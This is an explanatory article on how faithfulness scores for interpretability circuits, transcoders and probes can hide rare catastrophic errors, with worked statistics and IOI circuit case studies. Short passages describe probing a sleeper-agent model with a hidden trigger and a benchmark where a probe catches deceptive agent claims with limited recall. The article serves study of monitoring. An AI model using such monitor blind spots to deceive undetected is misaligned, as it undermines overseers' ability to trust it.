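# Heavy-tailed error in faithfulness metrics: why averages can hide catastrophic failures

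## What does it mean to call a circuit, replacement model or probe faithful?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. A large language model has billions of parameters, too many for anyone to follow by hand, so researchers usually explain the full model using a simpler stand-in. They may keep a small part of the network and switch off the rest, replace some of its layers with more readable ones, or train a small classifier to detect one property of its internal state. Calling a stand-in faithful means claiming that it matches the full model, and the evidence for the match is usually a single average over many inputs.

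### Circuits, replacement models and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. The numbers these components compute on a particular input are their activations.

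A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. The most studied one is in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour, which they called indirect object identification (IOI), to a set of attention heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes circuits for a whole task, like this one, from circuits for a single prompt. A task circuit counts as successful if it reproduces the full model's performance on a dataset of prompts for that task.

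Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations as a short list of active "features" drawn from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the activations from that list. It is trained to keep the rebuild accurate and the list short. On the word "bank" in a sentence about fishing, for example, a feature for river banks might be active while a feature for investment banks stays at zero.

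A transcoder has the same sparse form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. If a layer computes the absolute value of a number, a transcoder can reproduce that computation with two features, one active for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reported that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

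Putting such parts back into the network gives a replacement model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built one from an 18-layer language model. They left attention unchanged and replaced all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. The largest version, with 10 million features, matched the full model's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the full model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy cases.

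A probe, which is much smaller, is a classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts some property, such as whether the network is about to misbehave. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which MacDiarmid and colleagues probed a "sleeper agent", a model in which a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid's team took the average activations on prompts where the assistant answers "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous, subtracted the average where it answers "no", and scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction.

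### How ablation isolates a circuit

A circuit cannot run by itself because its components take inputs from the rest of the network. Researchers therefore run the whole network and ablate, or overwrite, the activations of every component outside the circuit. Zero ablation replaces these activations with zeros, mean ablation with each component's average activation over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its activation on another prompt. For the IOI circuit, the other prompt can be the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that nothing in it points to "Mary".

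A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on the ablation method used to compute it. If a component outside the circuit outputs 5 on every prompt in the dataset, zero ablation changes its output to 0 and may break the circuit, while mean and resample ablation leave it at 5, as Niels and Iván point out in a forum post on circuit metrics. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the general rule that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the prompts and keep what is constant. The IOI circuit therefore only has to choose the right name under mean ablation, but under zero ablation it also has to include whatever establishes that a name should come next.

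### Same outputs or same steps

"Faithful" has two meanings here, and a stand-in can satisfy one without the other. Output faithfulness means the stand-in gives the same outputs as the full model. Mechanistic faithfulness means it reaches them by the same internal steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by quite different steps.

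Olah illustrates the gap with a toy model that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list, handling every position separately. He trained a transcoder to imitate this model on random lists, but made one list (three ones followed by zeros) recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder memorised the answer for that list, developing a feature that responds to the list as a whole and outputs all the absolute values at once. The full model has no such special case.

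To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to the replacement model until all of its activations and outputs exactly equal those of the full model. The output error on that prompt is then zero by construction, so it does not establish whether the two models work in the same way. To test this, they made matching changes to the activations of both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related fault in a small logical model, where the transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that had matching behaviour. A probe may also detect information that is present in the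 activations but plays no role in what the model does.

Nearly all common faithfulness scores measure outputs or activations. Mechanism still matters to anyone who relies on these scores, because two different mechanisms that give the same results on the tested inputs may give different results on others.

### Measuring the error on one input

Let e(x) be the per-input error: the size of the mismatch between stand-in and full model on input x. For language models a frequent choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities,

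e(x) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) ),

where P(t) is the full model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the stand-in's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The unit is the nat. If only two tokens were possible and the full model gave them 90% and 10%, a stand-in with the same probabilities would have an error of 0. One that gave them 50% each would have an error of 0.37 nats, and one that gave the likelier token only 0.1% would have an error of 5.9 nats. There is no upper limit.

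A coarser measure sets e(x) to 0 when the two agree on the most likely token and to 1 otherwise. These measures can rank stand-ins differently. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small shift in probability can flip a nearly tied answer, while a larger shift elsewhere can leave the answer unchanged.

What counts as one input also matters. Geng and colleagues run each prompt with replacement activations from three other prompts, then average over those runs and the scored positions before averaging over prompts, so e(x) is itself already an average.

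### Averages, and ratios of averages

Geng and colleagues' main faithfulness score is the negative of the mean KL divergence, which is a plain average of per-input errors. Top-token agreement, such as the 50% above, is also a plain average, in which each input scores 1 if the top tokens match and 0 if they don't.

Logit difference recovered is less straightforward. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. In the IOI task, the logit difference is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and the score expresses the circuit's difference as a percentage of the full model's:

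logit difference recovered = 100% × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference).

We can apply this to a dataset by averaging the logit differences before taking the percentage, or by taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging. Say the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100% even though it is off by 1.0 on each prompt, because the undershoot on the first prompt cancels the overshoot on the second. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first and reported 87% for their circuit. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gives substantially higher figures.

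Loss recovered, a standard score for sparse autoencoders and transcoders, is a ratio of averages too. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over a body of text. Researchers measure it for the full model, for the model with reconstructed activations in place of the originals, and for the model with those activations ablated:

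loss recovered = (ablated loss − stand-in loss) / (ablated loss − full model's loss).

If the loss is 8.0 for the ablated model, 3.5 for the stand-in and 3.0 for the full model, the stand-in scores 90%. If the ablated model's loss were 13.0 instead, the same stand-in would score 95%.

The fraction of variance unexplained concerns activations instead of outputs. If h(x) is the original activation, r(x) its reconstruction and m the average activation, then

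fraction of variance unexplained = average of ‖h(x) − r(x)‖² / average of ‖h(x) − m‖²,

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. This is again one average over another, and a low value does not guarantee matching outputs. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the same transcoder whose replacement model matched the top token only half the time. Errors in one layer feed into the next.

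Probes need other scores because a probe outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of true cases above that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases above it. Both are averages of zeros and ones over individual inputs. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is an average over pairs of inputs and involves no per-input error.

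*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe for false claims in records of agents' work. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless turns would raise an alarm, recall was 18.9%, or 7 of the 37 deceptive records. Recall rose to 56.8% at a 2% false-alarm rate and to 100% at 5%.

### Ten errors, six summaries

Once there is an error for every input, the mean is only one way to summarise them. Here are ten invented KL errors, in nats and in order of size:

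0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 4.70

| Statistic | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The sum divided by the number of inputs | 0.50 |
| Median | The middle of the ordered list | 0.03 |
| Tail quantile (90th percentile) | The error that only 10% of inputs exceed | 0.09 |
| Tail mean, or CVaR (worst 20%) | The average error over the worst 20% of inputs | 2.40 |
| Exceedance probability (above 1 nat) | The share of inputs with an error above 1 nat | 10% |
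| Worst case | The largest error in the stated set, here the ten inputs | 4.70 |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance. The tail quantile, the tail mean and the exceedance probability each depend on a chosen fraction or threshold, and mean little without it. The 90th percentile here is just below the one large error, whereas the worst 20% includes it. Because the list is so short, the method of calculation also matters, and software that interpolates between neighbouring values would put the 90th percentile at 0.55.

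Nine of the ten errors lie far below the mean of 0.50, and one lies far above it. If the largest error were 47 instead of 4.70, the mean would rise to 4.73 and the tail mean to about 23.5, but the median, the 90th percentile and the exceedance probability would not change.

### What "heavy-tailed" means

Strictly, a distribution of errors is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. If errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, about one input in 22,000 has an error above 10, and about one in 485 million has an error above 20. If the chance of an error above t is instead 1/(1 + t)², the distribution is heavy-tailed and its mean is still 1, but the figures are one in 121 and one in 441. Doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 divides the chance of exceeding it by about 22,000 in the exponential case and by less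 than 4 in the heavy-tailed case.

People often use the term more loosely, for any distribution with a few very large values. The ten errors above qualify in that sense, though no list of ten numbers could establish the strict property. The strict property also requires an error measure with no upper limit, such as KL divergence, so an error that can only be 0 or 1 cannot have it.

A mean error of 0.50 nats could come from the list above or from ten inputs with an error of 0.50 nats each. Someone about to rely on the stand-in for an eleventh input would expect a moderate mismatch if the errors were all equal, but almost none if they were like those in the list, with some chance that the stand-in is badly wrong. A reader can't tell from the mean alone which of these to expect.

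## How can a good average coexist with very bad failures?

A low average error can coexist with very large errors on single inputs for several reasons. The large errors may be so rare that they hardly move the average. Errors in opposite directions may offset each other. The test sample may also be too small to give a reliable average. These problems have different remedies, and more than one can affect the same score.

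### Rare failures barely move the mean

Suppose a stand-in has an error of 0.01 nats on 9,999 of every 10,000 inputs and an error of 20 nats on the remaining one. An error of 20 nats is extreme. It arises, for example, when the full model is certain of a token to which the stand-in gives a probability of about one in 485 million. The usual summaries barely register it:

| Statistic | Value (nats) |
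|---|---|
| Mean | 0.012 |
| Median | 0.01 |
| Tail quantile (99.9th percentile) | 0.01 |
| Tail mean (worst 0.1%) | 2.0 |
| Worst case | 20 |

The errors on 10,000 inputs add up to 9,999 × 0.01 + 20 = 119.99, so the mean is 0.012. The 99.9th percentile is still 0.01 because only 0.01% of inputs fail. The tail mean averages the worst ten inputs in 10,000, which are the failure and nine ordinary ones, so it is (20 + 9 × 0.01) / 10, or about 2.

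Even the worst-case error reveals the failure only if the test set includes the failing input. A random test set of 1,000 inputs misses it with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, and then every statistic in the table is 0.01. If the test set includes it once, the mean is 0.03. After release, ten million queries from the same distribution would include the failing input about 1,000 times.

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 also scores well on average but does badly on rare inputs, in this case the prompts that GPT-2 itself gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuit's choice of name with GPT-2's, separately for prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly and incorrectly. Under mean ablation, the circuit recovered 0.956 of the average logit difference, where 1 is full recovery. It agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the correct answers but only 15.2% of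 the errors. In a separate set of 26,000 prompts, GPT-2 made 225 errors, and the circuit reproduced 32 of them. A circuit that matched every correct answer and none of the errors would still agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of that set.

These mismatches may be small in nats, since a model's errors are often near-ties that a slight change can flip. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the errors with correct answers that GPT-2 had chosen by equally narrow margins, and a gap in agreement remained in every IOI test. When they restored 63 omitted combinations of attention head and token position, the share of reproduced errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. So the circuit had left out computation that matters mostly on a small fraction of prompts. Because it usually picks the right name when GPT-2 picks the wrong one, it is a poor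 guide to why GPT-2 makes those errors.

The rarity of errors explains why the average hides this gap, but it doesn't fully explain why the gap exists. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the full model was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find a circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. In another test on IOI, the team gave errors half the total weight when searching for a circuit. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

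Dilution can also occur within a single input's activations: the fraction of variance unexplained can look good because one high-variance direction dominates it.

### An earlier case: averaged feature attributions

Averaging has also produced misleading summaries of feature attributions, an older kind of explanation that scores each input feature's influence on one prediction. To describe a model as a whole, popular tools such as SHAP average the absolute scores over a dataset and rank the features by the result. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third, yet it was among the three most influential features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean score (0.43 against 0.73) but was in the top three for 34%.

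Here a minority of large values raised the mean and made a feature look more generally important than it was, whereas in the 10,000-input example the large value is too rare to raise the mean much. Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten developers, all of whom used these averaged rankings somewhere in their work. Some already knew of the problem. When seven of them later also saw rankings based on other statistics, they became less sure what the model had learned.

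### Errors in opposite directions cancel

SHAP's rankings average absolute values, so positive and negative scores cannot offset each other. Many circuit scores lack this protection.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3 on every IOI prompt, while the circuit's is 6 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. The circuit's average is also 3, so the ratio of averages is 100%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 0%, which also average to 100%. But the circuit's logit difference is off by 3 on every prompt. The full model's odds for the right name over the wrong one are about 20 to 1, while the circuit's are about 400 to 1 on half of the prompts and even on the others.

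The 87% reported for the IOI circuit is a ratio of two averages. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 and 3.10 for the circuit. The 0.46 gap between these averages does not limit how large the gap can be on any one prompt.

Miller and colleagues found wide variation across individual prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. Part of this variation was systematic, with higher scores when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary went to the store, John bought") than when it came second. They concluded that the circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts, and that a circuit with such a spread may result partly from balancing very high scores against very low ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites this masking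 of individual failures as a known weakness of aggregate scores.

Researchers still use signed averages. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, built its circuits by starting with the 100 highest-scoring connections and adding 20 at a time until the average percentage recovered was between 99% and 101%. A circuit that scored 200% on half of the prompts and 0% on the others would have met that condition. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, also averages a ratio over prompts, scaled so that full ablation scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

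According to that paper, the scaling typically keeps faithfulness between 0 and 1, but some prompts score higher. In one of the tests by Miller and colleagues, the median prompt scored well over 100%. Scores above 1 can make up for low scores elsewhere in the average. If every prompt scored between 0 and 1, this cancellation would hardly matter, and an average of 0.99 would leave room for only a few bad prompts.

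The simplest remedy is to drop the sign before averaging. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) averages the absolute or squared difference between the two models' scores on each input. In the example, the mean absolute error is 3 and the mean squared error is 9, and either would reveal the problem. KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't need this correction. Loss recovered needs it because positive and negative differences can cancel. If the full model's loss is 3 on each of two tokens and the stand-in's is 1 and 5, both average 3 and the stand-in scores 100%.

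Two points favor keeping the ratio of averages. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that most search methods choose connections by their average contribution over all prompts, so a score based on averages matches the search's objective. They also note that percentages for single prompts can become very large when the full model's difference is close to zero, and a few such prompts can then dominate the average.

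Both arguments are reasonable, but neither requires the errors to keep their signs. The version that Wu and colleagues recommend adds up the differences before taking the absolute value, so the circuit with 6 and 0 has an unfaithfulness of zero. One could instead add up the absolute differences and divide by the sum of the full model's absolute differences. That would still give little weight to prompts with tiny denominators, and the same circuit would have an error of 100%.

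### Some means take very long to settle

So far we have assumed that the true mean is known. In practice, researchers estimate it from a sample, and when errors are heavy-tailed, the estimate can improve very slowly as the sample grows.

The Pareto distribution is a standard example. Its errors have a minimum m, and the chance of an error above t is

P(error > t) = (m / t)^a for t ≥ m.

The number a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Take an index of 1.5 and a minimum of 0.01 nats. To find the mean, one can add up the contributions of all errors up to some limit T and then let T grow:

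contribution to the mean = 3m × (1 − √(m/T))

contribution to the mean square = 3m² × (√(T/m) − 1)

As T grows, the mean approaches 3m, which is 0.03 nats. The mean square grows without limit, so the variance is infinite. The median error is only 0.016 nats, and much of the total comes from a small share of inputs:

| Worst fraction of inputs | Smallest error in it (nats) | Average error in it (nats) | Share of all error |
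|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.215 | 0.646 | 21.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 13.9 | 4.6% |
| One in a million | 100 | 300 | 1% |

With exponentially distributed errors (and no minimum above zero), the worst 1% would account for only 5.6% of the total.

Because the variance is infinite, the sample mean becomes accurate more slowly as the sample grows. In a sample of n inputs, the largest error is typically around m × n^(2/3), the level that one input in n exceeds. Divided by n, that one error adds about m × n^(−1/3) to the sample mean. The sample mean's typical error also shrinks like n^(−1/3), whereas with finite variance it would shrink like n^(−1/2). Going from 1,000 test inputs to a million therefore makes the estimate about 10 times more accurate instead of about 32 times. The usual error bars don't show this, because they rely on a variance estimated from the same sample.

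A typical sample also understates the mean. Sample means are correct on average, but a few samples contain a huge error and come out far too high, so most of the others come out too low. For an index of 1.5, about two large samples in three understate the mean. The shortfall is usually modest, and the median estimate from samples of 1,000 inputs is roughly 4–5% too low. However, about one such sample in 90 contains an error above 20 nats, which by itself adds at least 0.02 to an estimate that should be 0.03.

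Real KL errors can even be infinite. Wu and colleagues found that this sometimes happened in Pythia-160M, a small language model, when rounding turned very small probabilities into exact zeros. One such input makes the whole mean infinite. Setting a floor under the stand-in's probabilities prevents this by capping the error, at 20.7 nats for a floor of one in a billion. The variance is then finite, so the mean eventually converges at the faster rate as the sample grows. But in the Pareto example only about one input in 90,000 would come near the cap, so much smaller samples would behave almost as if there were no cap.

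The errors of a particular stand-in may not follow a Pareto distribution, and data can appear to have a heavy tail when they don't. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored text from four language models for toxicity on 30,000 prompts each. Fits to the raw scores gave indices of about 0.8 to 1.1, which would mean heavier tails than in the example here. But the scores run from 0 to 1, and the fit was poor for most of the models. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the fits were good and the tails were light. Toxicity scores are not stand-in errors, so this doesn't settle how KL errors behave, but it is a good reason to treat the index of 1.5 as an illustration.

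### What a low mean does guarantee

A true mean does limit how common large errors can be. If a fraction p of inputs have an error of at least t, they contribute at least p × t to the mean, and the other inputs cannot contribute less than zero. This gives Markov's inequality:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ mean error / t.

In the example with one failure in 10,000, the mean is 0.012 nats, so errors of 20 nats or more can affect at most 0.012 / 20 of inputs, or 6 in 10,000, compared with the actual 1 in 10,000. Over ten million queries, this bound allows about 6,000 such failures, which may be acceptable if each is a wrong word in a summary but not if each is a missed attack. By the same reasoning, errors of 1 nat or more can affect at most 1.2% of inputs, and the tail mean over the worst 0.1% can be at most 0.012 / 0.001 = 12 nats, compared with an actual value of about 2.

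The inequality limits how often large errors can occur, but it can't show which of two stand-ins gives fewer wrong answers. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of same-sized circuits found by automated methods for four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better mean KL divergence matched the full model's answers less often on new prompts. Rare large errors have not been shown to be the cause. Restoring some of the full model's original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected cases, which suggests that the ablation was partly responsible.

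Markov's inequality also depends on three conditions, each of which can fail in practice. One is that errors must be non-negative. In the cancellation example, the signed errors are +3 and −3 and their mean is zero, so applying the inequality would wrongly rule out the +3 error that occurs on half of the prompts.

The formula requires the true mean, not a sample estimate. If the 9,999 ordinary errors were exactly 0 instead of 0.01, nine in ten test sets would have a mean of 0, and the formula would wrongly rule out failures of any size. An upper confidence limit on the mean could replace the estimate, but a valid one is hard to get from a sample that may not contain the largest errors.

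The inputs must also keep coming from the same distribution. If the failing input becomes 100 times more common after release, 1% of queries will have an error of 20 nats, well above the limit of 0.06%, and the mean will rise from 0.012 to 0.21. Someone who finds the failing input can make all of their queries fail by submitting it repeatedly.

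## How badly do circuits fail on their worst inputs, and are those failures real?

Most circuit studies publish averages, so direct measurements of the worst errors are scarce. The fullest set comes from *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which searched for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model and found large errors on harmless-looking sentences. Later work has shown that some extreme circuit scores are artifacts of the scoring formula, so it is unclear how many of the reported failures would remain under a better measure.

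### A million pairs of prompts for each circuit

One of the three is the IOI circuit. Another, also in GPT-2 small, performs the greater-than task, which is to complete sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where any two-digit number above 94 makes sense. The third comes from a small four-layer model that has attention but no MLPs. It completes a docstring, the note in a Python program that describes a function's parameters. The right answer is the next undescribed parameter.

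For each task, the two researchers drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts, which follow the same pattern with different contents. They ran the circuit on all one million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, taking the activations for resample ablation from the corrupted prompt. They ablated connections instead of whole components, so a component could send its normal output along connections inside the circuit and its output on the corrupted prompt along all the others. The error on each pair is the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's.

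| Error in nats | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Median | 5.12 | 3.66 | 2.07 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10.81 | 9.46 | 4.63 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | 5.57 | 5.64 | 3.09 |

Both the maximum and mean errors are high. If GPT-2 is almost certain of a name, a circuit with an error of 5.15 nats gives that name a probability of about 0.6%. The mean KL divergence for the IOI circuit is enough to show that something is wrong.

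The average that Wang and colleagues published for the same circuit, 87% of the logit difference, did not reveal these failures. It compares only the logits of the two names. In eight of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's first choice was "them", which has no effect on that score. The ablations also differed, since Wang's team overwrote attention heads with averages, while the later test overwrote connections with activations from one other sentence.

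That sentence could be quite different from the clean one. In the original IOI data, a corrupted prompt kept the object and the place and changed only the names, but here any clean prompt could be paired with any corrupted one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by pointing out that the published explanation of the circuit gives no role to the object or the place. If that explanation is right, changing them should make little difference.

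### What happens on the worst pairs

The largest IOI error occurred on the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", with activations from a sentence in which Daniel gives someone a drink. GPT-2's top prediction is "Tiffany", while the circuit's top three are "them", "the" and "Daniel".

Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic. When they grouped all the pairs by object, the upper percentiles of error were especially high for these two, although some other objects and combinations of object and place also did badly. The top ten pairs are weaker evidence for this pattern than they seem, because four involve a basketball and the four with a kiss all share one clean prompt, about Erica and Justin.

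The object in the prompt also affects how well the full GPT-2 model does the task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave the model 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects. It failed to continue with the right name on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. They counted any other first word as a failure, which is stricter than comparing the two names. Across five random draws of the prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%. Averaging over objects therefore combines prompts on which the full model behaves very differently.

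They tried to explain the pattern using a sparse-autoencoder feature labelled "cryptographic keys", which was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. This suggested that GPT-2 was confusing two senses of "keys". But when they removed the feature's contribution, accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of recovering. The romantic-object hypothesis rests on a similar correlation, so it could also be wrong, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso leave the search for a mechanism to future work.

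The docstring failures look different. Seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function with "file" among its parameters. In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", which does not appear in the clean prompt. Components outside the circuit can evidently carry a parameter name to the output, so the circuit is incomplete. But "file" came from the ablation, and the circuit would not have predicted it with a different corrupted prompt.

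The greater-than circuit had no comparable failures. Its most likely answer matched GPT-2's in all ten of its worst pairs. The errors are largest when the clean year is high and the corrupted year is low, for example 94 and 01. If GPT-2 spread its probability evenly over the five numbers above 94, and the circuit spread its probability evenly over the 98 numbers above 01, the error would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0 nats. This accounts for much, but not all, of the maximum error of 5.31.

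Some of the published figures contradict each other. For a prompt about Allison and Kevin, the list of worst IOI pairs gives an error of 13.50 nats, yet the circuit's most likely next word is "Allison", the same as GPT-2's. GPT-2 gives that name about 90 times the probability of any other word, so an error of 13.50 would require the circuit to give it a probability of roughly one in 700,000. But the most likely of about 50,000 tokens must have a probability of at least one in 50,000. A second IOI pair and one docstring pair have the same problem. The listed errors and answers probably come from different computations, so the exact sizes of the errors in this test may be unreliable.

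### Are the tails heavy?

The largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The largest errors here are 5.6 standard deviations above the mean for the IOI and docstring circuits and 3.1 for the greater-than circuit. By this comparison, the IOI and docstring errors have slightly thicker tails than a normal distribution, as the researchers say, and the greater-than errors have thinner ones. None of the three looks heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

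The comparison slightly understates how extreme the circuits' worst errors are, because the million pairs reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and are not independent. The researchers suggest the cautious approach of treating them as 1,000 draws when estimating percentiles. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is typically 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the true benchmark is between 3.2 and 4.9 standard deviations.

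In a second, more informative test, they instead drew a million pairs independently and matched them as in the original datasets, so that an IOI prompt and its corrupted version had the same object and place.

| Error in nats, matched pairs | IOI | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Median | 0.42 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.85 | 6.06 | 0.46 |
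| Maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |
| Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean | 15.47 | 9.19 | 8.47 |

The circuits do much better on these pairs, but their averages are now a worse guide to the largest errors. The largest IOI error is 15 times the mean, compared with less than 3 times in the mixed test. Someone who saw only the mean of 0.59 would conclude that the circuit is a rough but usable copy and would not expect errors of almost 9 nats on sentences of the same kind.

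Even the IOI errors are not clearly heavy-tailed. Under the strict definition, a heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. An exponential distribution with the same mean as the IOI errors would have a median of 0.41, a 99th percentile of 2.72, a 99.9th percentile of 4.08 and a typical maximum of about 8.5 in a million draws. The measured values are very close to these, so the IOI errors lie near the boundary. The largest error on the greater-than task is also many standard deviations from the mean, but it is only 0.60 nats, which is too small to matter for most uses of a circuit.

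On the worst matched IOI pairs, the circuit gives a clearly wrong answer. In one, Stephen and Jacob are having fun at a house, and the prompt ends "Jacob gave a necklace to". GPT-2 continues with "Stephen", but the circuit strongly prefers "Jacob". In all ten listed pairs, the circuit chooses the giver's name, which is the mistake the IOI circuit is supposed to prevent. The listed errors are also consistent with the listed answers.

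Part of the difference between the two tests could be due to the template rather than the matching. The ten worst mixed IOI pairs all use the wording "went to the", while the ten worst matched pairs all use "had a lot of fun at the".

### How much depends on the ablation?

Miller and colleagues measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness while varying one choice in the method at a time. The score was substantially higher when they ablated connections instead of whole components, and lower when they ablated every token position instead of only the positions named in the circuit. When they ablated whole components, resample ablation gave a lower score than mean ablation. The score rose when they used more prompts to compute the average activations. In some of these tests, typical scores were far enough from 87% that the circuit's discoverers might have trusted it less or chosen different connections.

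Resample ablation can also introduce a wrong answer, as it did with "file". Miller also tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B, a larger language model. The circuit recalls which of three sports a famous player is known for. Under mean ablation it often chose the right sport, but under resample ablation its accuracy was 0%. The corrupted prompt always named a player of a different sport, so the ablated parts of the network pushed towards a particular wrong answer. The result does not overturn the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate everything needed to use it.

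There is also not always a single correct circuit to judge a failure against, because zero ablation destroys information that is constant across inputs, while resample ablation keeps it. Miller's team studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only token positions. A circuit without that connection works perfectly under resample ablation but fails under zero ablation.

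Searching over ablations can uncover failures, just as searching over prompts can. Wang and colleagues removed the same attention heads from the IOI circuit and from GPT-2, then compared the two average logit differences. These should stay close if the circuit contains everything relevant, and they did when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But when Wang and colleagues chose heads to remove one by one to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of GPT-2's original logit difference. These gaps are averages over prompts, so even inspecting every prompt under the standard ablation would not reveal them.

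### Different templates, different circuits

Some circuits may fail on certain prompts because the full model uses other components for those prompts. Wu and colleagues scored every connection in the model on each of 1,000 prompts, selected a separate circuit for each prompt, and measured how many connections the circuits shared. One task was subject–verb agreement, where a prompt such as "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group but almost none between circuits from different groups. The template also affected the circuits for IOI and greater-than, and those in Pythia-160M.

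These differences can make a circuit favour the wrong answer. In one case, the team ran a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" on a second prompt, "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gives the correct verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. The circuit found on the second prompt gave the correct form 7 points more, but the circuit found on the first gave it 22 points less.

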